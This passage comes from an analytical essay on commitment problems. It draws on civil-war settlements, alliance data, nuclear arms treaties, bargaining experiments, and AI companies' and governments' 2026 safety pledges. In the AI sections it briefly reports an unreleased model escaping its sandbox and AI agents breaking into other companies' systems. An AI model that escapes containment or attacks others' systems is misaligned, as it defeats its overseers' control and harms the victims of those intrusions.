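| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
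| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Cease-fire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Overall, war resumed after 12% of victories and 22% of negotiated settlements. After allowing for how deadly each war was and whether it concerned identity or territory, Toft estimates that a negotiated settlement raised the chance of renewed war by 27 percentage points relative to other endings.

The raw gap rests on very few wars. If three settlements had failed instead of five, the failure rate would have been 13%, almost the same as for victories. If the two endings were equally durable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about one time in five. Toft's adjusted results are statistically stronger, but the finding for negotiated settlements loses significance when she adds national income. She attributes this to missing income data for more than half the cases. She also reports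 that rebel victories seem to drive the result. Government victories, which are closer to a dominant power putting down a challenge, did only slightly better than negotiation.

Other researchers have reached different answers using different lists of wars. Quinn, Mason and Gurses found that ethnic revolutions and wars of secession were no more likely to recur than other wars, but Toft finds that wars over identity are more likely to. She attributes the disagreement to their data, which leave out some wars of independence and some failed settlements. When a dataset has only about 20 settlements, the choice of which cases to include can change the result.

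There is also a selection problem. Wars that ended in negotiation lasted 173 months on average and those that ended in victory lasted 66, although Toft's figures add together the episodes of wars that resumed. Presumably many of the long wars were ones that neither side could win. The most useful comparison would be between settling such a war and fighting on for a victory that might not have come.

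A settlement's terms and their enforcement seem to matter as much as having a settlement. *Civil War Termination* (2013) reports that talks often fail over disarmament, the merging of armies or the sharing of political power. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, against 55% of wars between states. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. Outsiders may prefer to guarantee agreements that look likely to hold, which would exaggerate their effect, but that alone can't easily explain a 100% success rate.

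One reason for the difference between civil and international wars is that former enemies inside one country usually have to disarm and live under a single government, and whoever controls the new army can then break the deal. States that sign a treaty keep their armies, so each can go on enforcing it. Rivals who agreed to hand their AI systems to a joint body would be closer to the civil-war case and would need to worry much more about who controlled that body.

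Wars that end in victory resume less often because the loser has no organisation left to fight with, but this also makes it hard for the loser to challenge the terms. A stable tyranny therefore counts as a success if settlements are judged by how rarely war resumes.

### How often allies keep their word

Alliances allow a more direct count of how often states keep their promises, because the promises are in writing and a war shows whether states keep them. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), written for Norway's defence research institute, reviews the estimates, which vary widely. The first studies, in the 1980s, counted only whether states joined their allies' wars, and found that they did in 27% and 23% of cases. But many treaties promise only to consult or stay neutral, or apply only to particular enemies. When Pakistan and India went to war in 1971, the United States had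 promised under one alliance to defend Pakistan only against communist aggression. In 2000, Leeds and colleagues compared what each state did with what its treaty required, and found that states had kept their commitments in 74.5% of cases up to 1945.

*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states fulfilled 50% of their alliance commitments in war, with 66% fulfilled before 1945 and only 22% afterwards. Storm gives the paper's figure for defence pacts alone as 41%. The newer *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* covers two hundred years and finds that states fulfilled about two-thirds of their commitments. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but attributes this to a small number of closely related cases.

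Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) used data from 1816 to 1944 and found that changes in a state's power, or in how it makes policy, strongly predicted whether it would break its alliance commitments. These changes correspond closely to the power-shift and type-shift problems. Major powers were also more likely than minor ones to break their commitments, which Leeds attributes to the fact that violations harm them less. These findings are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect of power shifts could be much larger with AI, because no state in the data gained strength nearly as fast as AI might allow.

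Leeds also found that non-democratic states broke more promises. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California's IGCC, disputes this, arguing that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege. A leading state's democratic constitution may therefore be less reassuring than Ikenberry hopes.

All these counts omit the most successful alliances, those that deterred an attack, because no war tested them. By Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's count, the United States has kept none of its alliance commitments since 1945, yet most of those alliances have survived. Storm argues that the method also leaves out help short of war. In the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan, the American navy helped supply the besieged garrisons without joining the fighting.

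Formal alliances last longer than they used to. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) found that an alliance had almost a one-third chance of disappearing within five years before the Second World War, and has had only a 5% chance since. If those rates stayed constant, half of all alliances would disappear in about nine years in the earlier period and in nearly seventy in the later one. Many recent alliances may have lasted because nobody has tested them, in which case how long they have lasted is a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis.

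### Arms treaties between equals

The United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves in 1972 because each could destroy the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and from 1974 only one. A country that could stop the missiles its rival had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike first, so each agreed to remain vulnerable.

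No court could enforce the treaty, but each side could watch the other from space and build more weapons if the other cheated. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied for years that it was a violation, and the United States refused to conclude further arms treaties until the Soviets dealt with it. In 1989 they admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. None of the leaders' promises described above led to a correction like this.

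The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the United States needed defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia called this a mistake and declared itself free of START II, a missile treaty that had never taken effect. By then Russia's economy was about a thirtieth the size of America's, so it could not threaten an expensive arms race as the Soviet Union once had. Its nuclear weapons still made it a near-equal rival, which prevented a war but did not keep the United States in the treaty.

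New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and provided for inspections. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. An October article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Садитесь, тройка!*, says that for the first time since the 1970s the two countries have no formal limits, no informal understandings and no talks on new ones. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain, but they do not limit arsenals.

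The two sides explain differently why New START was not extended. Kommersant reports that Vladimir Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, and that the United States did not want to restrict itself while China was building up its forces. A Russian envoy quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) says the United States wanted to be able to expand its forces quickly. Both explanations could be true, since a government worried about China would want to be able to do that.

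On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

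China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* (2026). Equal limits at a low level would force the two larger powers to destroy most of their weapons, and limits at today's numbers would keep China permanently behind. Donald Trump said before the summit that China had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for stopping its build-up.

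Moorhouse's argument that rivals should make a deal early assumes that neither side expects its position to improve. China can reasonably expect to have a larger nuclear arsenal in ten years, and therefore to get better terms, so it has a reason to wait. The growth of China's arsenal has also made the United States unwilling to renew nuclear limits with Russia alone. A pact between the two leading AI powers could fail in the same way if a third were catching up.

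## Laboratory and survey experiments on promises and power

Historical settlements differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one lasted and another did not. In a laboratory, researchers can change one feature of a bargain and keep the rest the same, but the participants are mostly students bargaining over small sums.

### Bargaining before a shift in power

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. Anonymous pairs divided a prize worth one point, or one dollar, in every round. The player who was about to become stronger made the offers, and the declining player could accept an offer or fight. A fight cost each player 0.2 points, and a computer then drew a winner, who received the whole prize in all remaining rounds. The declining player had a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first round but only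 30% from the second round onwards.

Tingley varied how long players could expect the game to last. For half of the students, the chance of another round was always 70%, so games averaged a little over three rounds. For the other half it was 30%, and most games ended after one round.

In many experiments a longer future helps people cooperate, because cheaters have more to lose. In this game it should make cooperation harder, since the declining player expects to spend more rounds in a weak position. With a 70% chance of continuing, an immediate fight is worth about 2.13 points to the declining player. The best peace it can count on is worth only 1.56, even if it gets the whole prize in the first round, so it should refuse every offer. With a 30% chance, a fight is worth 0.80 and peace can be worth up to 1.07, so it should accept any first offer of about 0.73 or more.

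Each student played 11 different partners, then played all 11 again. The table shows how often the declining player refused the first offer.

| Offers compared | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first run | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second run | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first run | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second run | 61% | 35% |

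The generous offers are the better test, because in theory stingy ones should fail in both groups. In the second run, the gap between the groups on generous offers was 26 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance. The gap for all offers was much weaker statistically. In a survey after the game, students who had faced the longer future also reported a higher minimum for the first offer they would accept.

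The theory was much worse at predicting how often people would fight. In the longer game, players accepted more than a third of first offers, though the theory predicted they would accept none. In the shorter game they refused about half, although an acceptable offer was always available. One reason is that offers in the shorter game were too low, averaging 0.56 in the first run and 0.63 in the second, against a benchmark of 0.73. Many of those fights therefore came from misjudgement or resentment, which a binding promise about later rounds would not have fixed.

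Players' choices moved closer to the theory's predictions as they gained experience. Tingley also ran the longer game with students in a course on game theory, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to refuse the first offer, though the margin of error includes no effect.

Every session had the same shift in power, and players could never make binding promises. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people fight partly because they fear being weaker later, but it does not measure how many fights such promises would prevent. Tingley suggests testing that next, and asks whether talk alone might be enough. He also cites a theoretical result by Chadefaux that the problem can disappear if the players can bargain over power itself, much as European states once did through "compensation".

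### Settlements that nobody enforces

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (working paper 2013, journal version 2015), Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues studied what happens when power stays equal. They put 198 university students into fixed pairs, which competed in each of 30 rounds for a prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. A coin flip provisionally gave the prize to one player, and each player then said whether they accepted the result. If either refused, they fought. Each could spend up to 100 francs, which they did not get back, and their chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending.

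If both players care only about money, each should spend 25 francs in a fight and expect a net gain of 25. The loser of the coin flip gets nothing by accepting the result, so they should always refuse. The researchers chose an all-or-nothing prize to make acceptance as hard as possible.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, every pair saw the coin flip. In the second, the coin flip took place only if both players asked for it. The third was the same, except that each player paid 5 francs once both had asked. The results below cover rounds 5 to 29 because behaviour was unsettled at the start and changed again near the end.

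| Version | Pairs | Both players asked for the coin | Losers who accepted | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 22 | (always shown) | 58% | 54% |
| Optional and free | 31 | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 46 | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most losers accepted the coin's result even though nobody could enforce it. Decency may partly explain this, but the long relationship also gave them a selfish reason. A pair that always respects the coin earns an average of 50 francs each per round, twice what fighting pays. A loser who refuses gains 25 francs now and risks losing 25 in every later round. If there were no fixed last round, and always at least an even chance of another, a purely selfish player could sensibly accept the loss. These players knew that the game would end, so in strict theory a selfish player would refuse a loss in the last round, therefore also in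 the round before, and so on back to the first. In practice, people seem not to reason that far back until the end is close. Because the pairs never changed, the experiment cannot separate a sense of obligation from the wish to keep a useful partner.

The 5-franc fee is a sunk cost, and in Patell and Guest's game a sunk cost cannot reveal good intentions, because an aggressive leader would accept any that a restrained one would. The fee should not deter a cheat in a single round here either. A player who respects the coin only after winning, and whose partner always respects it, gets 100 francs half of the time and fights for an expected 25 the other half, which averages 57.5 after the fee. An honest player with the same partner averages 45, and a pair that ignores the coin gets 25 each.

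Yet losers who had paid were much more likely to accept. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying signaled a willingness to cooperate. They doubt that players felt more bound by a procedure because they had chosen it, since a free choice made little difference. The signal probably works because cheating is soon discovered, and the partner can then stop asking for the coin while many rounds remain for the cheater to regret the loss. Rivals of a rising leader, by contrast, might discover a broken promise only when they could no longer respond.

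The fee did not make peace more common overall. Most pairs declined to pay, and four rounds in five ended in a fight, though some of those fights were nearly harmless. Five pairs that never used the coin earned more than 90 francs a round between them, and 90 was the most a pair could earn by paying the fee and respecting every result. These pairs must have spent very little on fighting, in effect keeping a truce without any procedure.

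Taken with Tingley's results, this suggests that a long future helps sustain a promise while the two sides remain equally strong, but can undermine one when their strength is about to change. The comparison is rough because a fight in Tingley's game ended bargaining permanently, so nobody could punish a cheat afterwards, whereas Kimbrough's pairs met again a minute later.

### A seller with no competitors

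Experiments on monopoly come closest to testing whether a lone leader suffers from being unable to bind itself. If Coase was right that a monopolist competes with its own later sales, a seller who can make a new offer later should start with a lower price than a seller who can make only one.

*Durable-Goods Monopoly* (Reynolds, 2000) compared sellers who had one, two or six trading periods. Average prices were below the monopoly price, which is the best price for a seller with only one period. But contrary to the prediction, opening prices were higher when sellers had more than one period. Prices then fell, and many buyers waited for the cuts.

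Cason and Sharma (2001), in *Durable Goods, Coasian Dynamics, and Uncertainty*, got results closer to the theory. One seller faced two buyers in a game that could always continue for another period. Median opening prices were roughly as low as predicted, and they were lower when later periods mattered more. Fanning and Kloosterman, economists who later ran their own test, point out that this second effect appeared in only one of the two versions of the game. Buyers still held out longer than the theory predicted.

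In two experiments from 1995, opening prices were above the monopoly level, contrary to Coase's conjecture. Researchers disagree about how well the experiments as a whole support the theory. Güth, Kröger and Normann (2002), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Privately Known Impatience*, see strong evidence that monopolists lose power when they sell a durable good, though many details do not fit. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, say that the earlier results almost entirely contradict the theory. The disagreement is partly about what counts as support. Prices were often below the monopoly level, but they frequently moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction when the researchers changed the length of the game or the players' patience.

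Güth and colleagues also show why a seller without competitors may not need to bind itself. Their model has one buyer and two trading periods. If the seller is in a great hurry and the buyer is not, the seller earns half as much as it would with a single fixed price. If the seller is patient and the buyer is in a great hurry, the seller earns a third more than with a fixed price, because it can charge a high price first and still sell later if the buyer refuses. They tested a milder version with 72 participants over 40 rounds, in which neither player knew how patient the other was. Patient buyers turned down profitable first offers more often than impatient ones did, and the data largely fitted the predictions. A dominant power might well be the side that can wait, in which case it would have less to gain from a promise.

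Fanning and Kloosterman provide the clearest case of someone gaining by being bound. In their experiment, 236 students at the University of Virginia divided 100 chips. One player proposed a split, and if the other refused, the proposer could try again with chips that had lost 5% of their value. In a comparison game, the proposer could make only one offer, and a refusal left both players with nothing. For some pairs, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder.

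Many people will reject a split they think unfair, even at a cost to themselves. A proposer who can make another offer will therefore tend to improve it after a refusal, and a responder who cares only about money has a reason to act as if they care about fairness. When the proposer's chips were worth more, proposers earned 28% less in the repeated game than in the single-offer game, and responders earned 52% more, so being held to one offer benefited proposers at the responders' expense. When chips were worth the same to both, earnings in the two games were about equal, because even proposers with a single chance offered close to half.

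Reynolds had doubted that any design would produce results consistent with Coase's theory. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that sellers in the earlier experiments cared about fairness as well as money. A seller who cares about fairness may refuse to cut the price because they resent giving a rich buyer a bargain, and a seller who only wants money can profit by doing the same. Güth and colleagues similarly suggest that sellers may feel bound by their own intentions. Either motive would give a seller some power to commit without outside enforcement, though nobody could safely count on a stranger having it.

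In all of these games, the weaker side could refuse to deal. The seller had no competitors, but it could not take the buyer's money. The results therefore apply to a dominant power only where it wants something that people can withhold.

### What larger stakes might change

In Kimbrough's experiment, a loser who accepted the result of the coin flip gave up about 25 cents. Participants took home an average of $25.24, including a $20 participation fee, and the lowest earner took home $16. Tingley's students earned an average of $17 in the shorter game and $24 in the longer one, including $10 for turning up. People who keep their word when so little money is at stake might not keep it when breaking it would give them lasting control over a rival.

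Higher stakes would also change the incentives to fight. In Tingley's game, a fight took a fifth of one round's prize from each player, which is tiny compared with what a war between nuclear powers would destroy. In the longer game, a self-interested declining player would have had an acceptable peace option if a fight had taken more than about 1.3 points from each side. That is over six times the actual loss and two-fifths of everything the pair could expect to divide. The high rate of refusals is therefore weak evidence of how often nuclear powers would attack.

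It is harder to say whether governments would follow the theory more closely than students do. Tingley expects people with experience of shifting power to behave as predicted sooner, and sees no clear reason why leaders would react to a longer future in the opposite way. He adds that his students leaned liberal, while conservatives tend to be more willing to support preventive war. However, his students needed practice before the predicted pattern became clear, and a government facing a rival's sudden lead in AI would get none. In the first run, the length of the game made no difference to refusals overall.

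Repetition also makes trust less risky to test in a laboratory, where a player who trusts the wrong partner loses a dollar and learns something useful for the next round. Rivals of a rising leader could learn much less this way because, as Leskelä warns, a good record at low stakes gives little assurance when the stakes keep rising.

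## What AI companies and governments have pledged, and what became of it

Companies that build advanced AI have made promises that could be worth billions of dollars, far more than the few cents at stake when students keep or break promises in a laboratory. Some of these companies have already found one of their promises too expensive to keep.

None of these companies is dominant. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story from 30 November 2026 carried by WPXI. The companies' pledges are therefore evidence about rivals, though one of them may be slightly ahead at any moment.

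### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, published four years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it feared a race that left no time for safety precautions.

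The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI would then give up its chance of winning so that the leader did not have to hurry. In Moorhouse's deals, the follower gets a guaranteed share of the prize in return, but the Charter contains no such guarantee. No other company is known to have made the same promise to OpenAI.

OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the other project was close enough to AGI and whether its values qualified. With companies only a few months apart, it could nearly always find a reason to say no. If a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would probably have almost the same chance, and it could sincerely believe it would get there first. The promise has clear force only if one project is far ahead.

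The clause was still in the Charter in June 2026, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left it out of the five principles he set for the company that April. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment. He adds that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns more, and promises to be open about when and why it does.

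At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI decides it has already built AGI, no rival can build it first, so the promise lapses without OpenAI breaking it.

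### A cap on profits, and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion and was to receive a portion of future profits, up to 100 times that investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. It got no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it capped investors' returns so that it would not have an incentive to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophic, and also to share the benefits.

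A $100 billion limit on profits barely constrained OpenAI when it was a small research company, but it began to matter once investors thought OpenAI might become one of the most valuable companies in the world. In late 2024, a group of investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became an ordinary business with no profit cap. OpenAI agreed on a new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

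The cap stood to benefit the general public, who had no hold over OpenAI's funding, at the expense of investors, whose money OpenAI needed to keep up with its rivals. The nonprofit's board could in principle have refused to give way, but OpenAI would then have risked falling behind. OpenAI dropped the cap long before anyone's profits had come near it.

OpenAI replaced it with a rule about who is in charge. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business and formally controls it. The business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', but its board decides how much weight to give each. OpenAI said in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep controlling the for-profit, and that this "will not change".

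California's attorney general put the terms in a signed memorandum, so this promise has an enforcer, which the cap never had. One term required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, an additional director who did not also sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The campaigners were unlikely to judge OpenAI generously, but the count of directors supports their conclusion.

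OpenAI has changed its own description of its purpose more freely. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. The legal purpose in its articles of incorporation is harder to alter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition opposed to the restructuring, states that this purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity and not "the private gain of any person".

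Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology and would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue. The two companies have since removed this clause in stages. In October 2025 Microsoft secured its rights until 2032 whatever happened. In April 2026 they agreed that the payments would continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a fixed total, and that OpenAI need not announce AGI at all (Exame, *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação*, 2026). Nobody broke a promise, because both companies agreed to the changes. But the parties to a contract can drop any term they both no longer want, and members of the public who had hoped this clause would keep AGI out of purely commercial hands had no say.

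### The Windfall Clause

In a more ambitious proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits, which they measured as a share of world economic output.

Suppose a company promised half of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is now about $115 trillion a year, so the threshold would be about $1.15 trillion. A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing, and one with a profit of $2.15 trillion would owe $500 billion. If the company thought it had a 1% chance of ever having such a year, the promise could earn it goodwill immediately at an average cost of $5 billion, or less after discounting for the wait.

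This is Moorhouse's argument for early deals applied to a company. The promise costs a company least while nobody knows who will win. A signed contract also gives the recipients something to take to court, unlike a later decision to be generous. The weakness is the power-shift problem, since a company earning several per cent of the world's income might have little to fear from a court.

No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, since anything above the investors' limit would have gone to the nonprofit, and it lasted about six years. Companies may have declined because few investors wanted the clause. But passing up a promise that would cost them money only if they made an enormous profit suggests that they either took the chance of such a profit seriously or thought the goodwill was worth very little.

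### Pausing only when ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, requires stronger safeguards as the company's models become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

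A company that is six months ahead of its rival can pause for four months and still be two months ahead. If it is one month ahead, the same pause leaves it three months behind. If the rival pauses too, the gap doesn't change. A company that pauses alone can therefore stop for no longer than its lead without losing first place. As rivals catch up, it can promise only a shorter pause, even though companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close.

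Companies have nevertheless paused without much of a lead. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman say that pausing did real harm to the company's competitive position, and that it does not know what standards its rivals apply.

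On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not gone well enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects.

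Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had recently estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did then. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

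The delay goes further than Anthropic's policy seems to require of a company with close rivals. But it was a decision rather than a commitment, since Anthropic set the standard, will judge whether it has met it, and can start training whenever it likes. A skeptic could add that both companies kept releasing advanced models during the autumn, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports, citing the Washington Post.

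### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies should slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies are improving their models faster than they can make them safe. He suggested three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
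2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Support for the remaining steps was vaguer. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who wrote only "Dario is right", endorsed the whole plan.

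Anthropic began to carry out its part on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they examine. METR may publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can ask for the removal of a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

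This is much stronger than the usual arrangement. Anthropic's lower tier of evaluators, which includes the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still needs permission to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions a wider concern that AI companies can influence supposedly independent reviews by controlling access and publication. The main doubt is whether there are enough evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compared the evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of them.

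Evaluators also have no power to stop anything. They can tell the public that a company has broken its word, but that constrains the company only as far as the public, its customers and its staff care. Anthropic invited its evaluators in and can presumably ask them to leave, although that would itself be a warning sign.

So within seven months Anthropic weakened its promise to stop and made a new promise to let evaluators inspect it. Much of the reason is that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, while one that admits six evaluators loses almost no time. If its rivals also admit evaluators, it learns whether they are as careful as they claim. OpenAI complained in November that it didn't know this about its rivals. Inspection could also make a joint pause possible later, because each company could check that the other had paused. Amodei gives this as a reason to begin with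 evaluators.

Recruitment may have helped the promise to spread. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes Amodei on this. Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi accepts that this happens, but thinks even the best current practice is badly inadequate and that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

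Cost is not the only possible explanation for Anthropic's two decisions. In September 2026, AI agents were reported to have broken into other companies' systems, a resignation from Anthropic drew wide publicity, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Public pressure might have led any company to promise outside scrutiny then, whatever its position. Anthropic might also have judged its lead differently in September than in February. Two decisions by one company are not enough to show which explanation is right.

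### A limit that rivals could check

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading projects could agree to cap how fast AI capabilities grow each year, with an international agency to inspect them. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman again raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). By the end of November, OpenAI was still proposing a starting point for common standards.

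One obstacle is that companies would have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower score is better. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company published its own scores even though this shows competitors where it stands. Giving competitors that information is a real sacrifice, which makes it a better signal than a speech.

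However, the measure covers only the first stage of training. Zvi observes that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages, so a treaty that capped perplexity in 2023 would have permitted almost all of it.

China is another obstacle. Amodei thinks slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If American companies took a year longer to reach a given level and Chinese companies kept up their pace, an American lead of eight months would become a deficit of four. He wants to prevent this by restricting exports of advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, but he also says "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The American companies can therefore agree to slow down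 only by as much as their joint lead allows. To slow down further, they need a deal with China or a much larger lead.

### What governments have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which Musk runs. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, strengthen their internal controls and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

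The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding". It matters mainly because it brought in companies that had made no such promise. Anthropic cites the accord and its own earlier commitment as background to its arrangement with METR. Altman has linked his hope for common limits to the accord's promise of shared standards.

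The reported terms ask companies to accept light restrictions, but none limits what the American government, whose country has the strongest AI industry, may do with AI. That government also opposed a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while China's president, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". If both governments expect a winner, each has reason to suspect that the other's talk of restraint is a tactic.

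After a meeting between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The September agreement set no limit on what either country may build. On 30 November Altman and Amodei were both still calling for limits, so the dialogue had presumably not produced any by then.

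A channel for incidents can be useful even without a limit. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked an American company in July, the United States could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. This would address hidden information, the first of Fearon's obstacles, but not the commitment problem.

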